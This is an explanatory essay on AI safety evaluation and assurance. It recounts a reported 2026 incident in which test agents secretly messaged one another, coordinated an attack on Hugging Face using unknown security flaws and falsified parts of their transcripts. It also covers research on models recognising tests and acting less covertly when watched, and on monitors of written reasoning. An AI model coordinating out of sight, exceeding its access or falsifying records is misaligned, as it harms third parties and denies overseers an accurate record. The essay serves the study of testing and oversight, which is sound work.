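About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had nothing to do with their tasks. They used previously unknown security flaws.

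The agents divided up the work. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed on parts of theirs. In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found nine that had received work that originally came from this agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to produce information for the others.

A test of a single agent can't reveal behaviour that depends on messages from other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wrote in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and then paused. Another agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. If testers had examined only the run up to that message, they would have recorded safe behaviour. Other agents read the same messages and refused to join in.

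Isolation was one of the assumptions represented by *A* in Li and colleagues' formula. While it held, the state of each test was one agent and its surroundings, and the testers could learn something about the next agent from the result for one. Once it failed, the state included 1,200 contexts, which form more than 700,000 pairs, and everything the agents had written to each other.

The incident also shows that a success rate is a poor measure of danger. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) remained unsolved by any OpenAI model. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. METR found that some tasks were impossible by mistake. A success rate would have treated an unsolved task the same way whether the agent gave up or attacked another company.

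The two investigations differ somewhat on the motive. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI says that looking up solutions online was a primary driver, but also that most of the agents already had the correct string.

The test designers had not accounted for collaboration between agents, but an internal OpenAI team knew it could happen because it had seen an agent using such a message board in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand that agents had been communicating, so testing resumed. Car engineers classify hazards as known or unknown, and this one was known to one team but not to another.

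OpenAI had also not applied the safeguards of its public products to this test. It estimates that its current monitoring, which reads the model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The monitoring may work less well in the next incident, because OpenAI improved its ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying this one. METR's account is also limited, because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, lacked data on a small share of the activity, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

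### Tests that a model can recognise

Sampling assumes that the system behaves in the sample as it will in service. That assumption can fail if the model can recognise a test. If a model never misbehaves in the tests it recognises, and behaves in the others as it would in service, only the unrecognised tests provide evidence about its behaviour in service. The table applies the rule for failure-free samples to 3,000 tests without a failure.

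| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that count | Highest failure rate still plausible in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | About 10% |
| 100% | 0 | No limit |

Running more tests helps in every row except the last, but the developer doesn't know which row applies. The usual calculation always gives 0.1%.

Systems behaved differently under test before language models existed. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Investigators could find the instructions responsible in the code, which they can't do with a trained network. Testing cars on ordinary roads also helps, and the equivalent for an agent is a test that looks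 like real work.

Models were already fairly good at distinguishing tests from real use in 2025. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. Given one example of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary conversations. The study asked the models to make this judgement, so the result shows that they could recognise tests, but not that they behaved differently in them.

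In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions, such as hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it was being tested. They found causal evidence that the model took fewer covert actions when it was aware of a test and more when it was not. Part of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

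Recognising a test doesn't always make an agent behave more safely. In the Hugging Face incident, many agents had read a public description of ExploitGym and reasoned that the scorer would check how they had found the string. They behaved dangerously because they were trying to satisfy the test, but OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding program of the public ChatGPT. A measured failure rate therefore applies to a model together with its setup, and it can greatly overestimate or underestimate the rate in real use.

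Testers also need a reliable record of what happened. The agent should not be able to edit that record, just as an autopilot should not be able to edit a flight recorder. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a much stronger kind of evidence in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee may be a bound on a probability rather than a certainty. The braking proof has the same three parts: the equations of motion, the requirement that the gap stay above zero, and the theorem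 prover.

This is already realistic for some of an agent's work. If an agent writes a program to sort a list, the specification is that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. A small, trusted checker can confirm a proof that the program meets this specification, so no one has to trust the agent. The specification still needs care, because if it omits the condition about the items, a program that always returns an empty list passes.

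In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson replied that such a guarantee, like those for the thermostat and the braking rule, can be no better than the model it relies on. He argued that nobody has an adequate model of the threats that most worry people, such as engineered diseases, or is likely to have one soon. Applying a model to a real place also requires accurate data about the place's current condition.

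A world model doesn't have to be detailed to be useful, though. The braking rule requires only an upper limit, *A*, on the engine's acceleration, not a prediction of what the driver will do. An analyst could similarly assume that an agent can do anything to the machines it can reach, and then prove that those machines have no connection to any others. The proof would still hold if someone found new flaws in the reachable machines. But the agent would have very little access, and it could still mislead the people who read its output. Dickson's objection is strongest for the agents people most want to use, which send messages, change shared files and buy things. A cautious model of their surroundings would rule out nearly every useful action, and nobody has written a more exact one.

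### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) sets a more modest goal. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model (one of the most capable models). OpenAI would like this documentation to meet the standard of a safety case but calls that an aspiration, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

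The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should remove faulty tasks that reward cheating, store transcripts where nobody can alter them, and block any run in which the model's test recognition exceeds a set limit. They should also hide the model's written reasoning from the automatic graders. Otherwise, training might teach the model to omit signs of misconduct from that reasoning, making misconduct harder for monitors to detect.

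The review process resembles practice in older safety-critical industries. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Each senior reviewer, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

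*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument about deploying a system in a given context. Such an argument is harder to make for a reinforcement learning run because the parameters keep changing, so it has to cover models that don't exist yet, as it would for a flight controller that learns in the air. OpenAI found that severe forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one run that contributed to the model behind the July attack. Evidence gathered at the start of that run would have been out of date by the end. Reviewing the safety case before a run continues helps if the reviews are frequent enough.

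Bloomfield and Rushby require engineers to trace requirements into code and also to show that any part of the system not derived from the requirements does no unacceptable harm. The second condition is harder to meet for a language model, where it covers nearly everything, than for conventional software, where it covers leftovers such as unused library functions. For example, a model that a company uses to fill in spreadsheets may also be able to find security flaws, an ability that was not part of the requirements for spreadsheets.

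OpenAI's documents may be useful even though they are not safety cases in the aviation sense. Writing them forces a team to state its assumptions, and if the assumption that agents are isolated had been written down, someone might have connected it with the observation in May. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on the blog thezvi, doubts that the proposals would be enough but considers them far better than current practice, if OpenAI fully carries them out. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use by staff or customers, and OpenAI's own executives hold the vetoes.

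OpenAI later proposed extending the idea to other companies. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), it wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross an agreed threshold of ability. Ability would be measured mainly by *perplexity*, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values would be hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also does not show which actions are dangerous, so it can only determine when developers must provide evidence of their safeguards. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the thresholds.

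### Verifying the parts around the model

Engineers can also leave the language model unverified and prove properties of the components around it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, takes this approach for vehicles, drones and robots. A *foundation model* is a large model, such as a language model, that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. In the agenda's design, the foundation model helps interpret scenes and suggest plans but never controls the machine directly.

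An explicit description of the scene sits between the model and the machine, listing objects, positions and relations that ordinary programs can check. If a warehouse robot's language model outputs a plan to carry a box to bay 4, a conventional program can check that the route exists and that, according to the description, no person is on it. A verified controller can then apply the braking rule as the robot moves. The proof covers a few quantities instead of every sentence the model could produce.

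Each connection between parts has a *contract*, which states what a part assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. A vision model that outputs "pedestrian" should also supply the evidence, the position, how long the answer is valid, the uncertainty, and the conditions in which the answer is reliable. If those conditions don't hold, it should report "unknown". In the Tempe crash, such a contract could have required the planning software to treat the changing labels as a warning. Foundation models may draft the contracts, but other tools have to check them.

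The agenda acknowledges that errors in perception carry over into the description, and that the link between observations and concepts is often incomplete in an open environment. If the vision model misses a person in the aisle, the checker approves the route. A safety monitor has the same weakness when its sensors can't detect the danger.

The design also depends on engineers being able to express the requirements in terms of objects and distances. For an agent that handles email, a contract can limit the recipients, the number of messages and the size of attachments, and an ordinary program can enforce all three limits. But a fraudulent invoice sent to a permitted address satisfies the contract, and the checker would have to interpret the content of the message to reject it.
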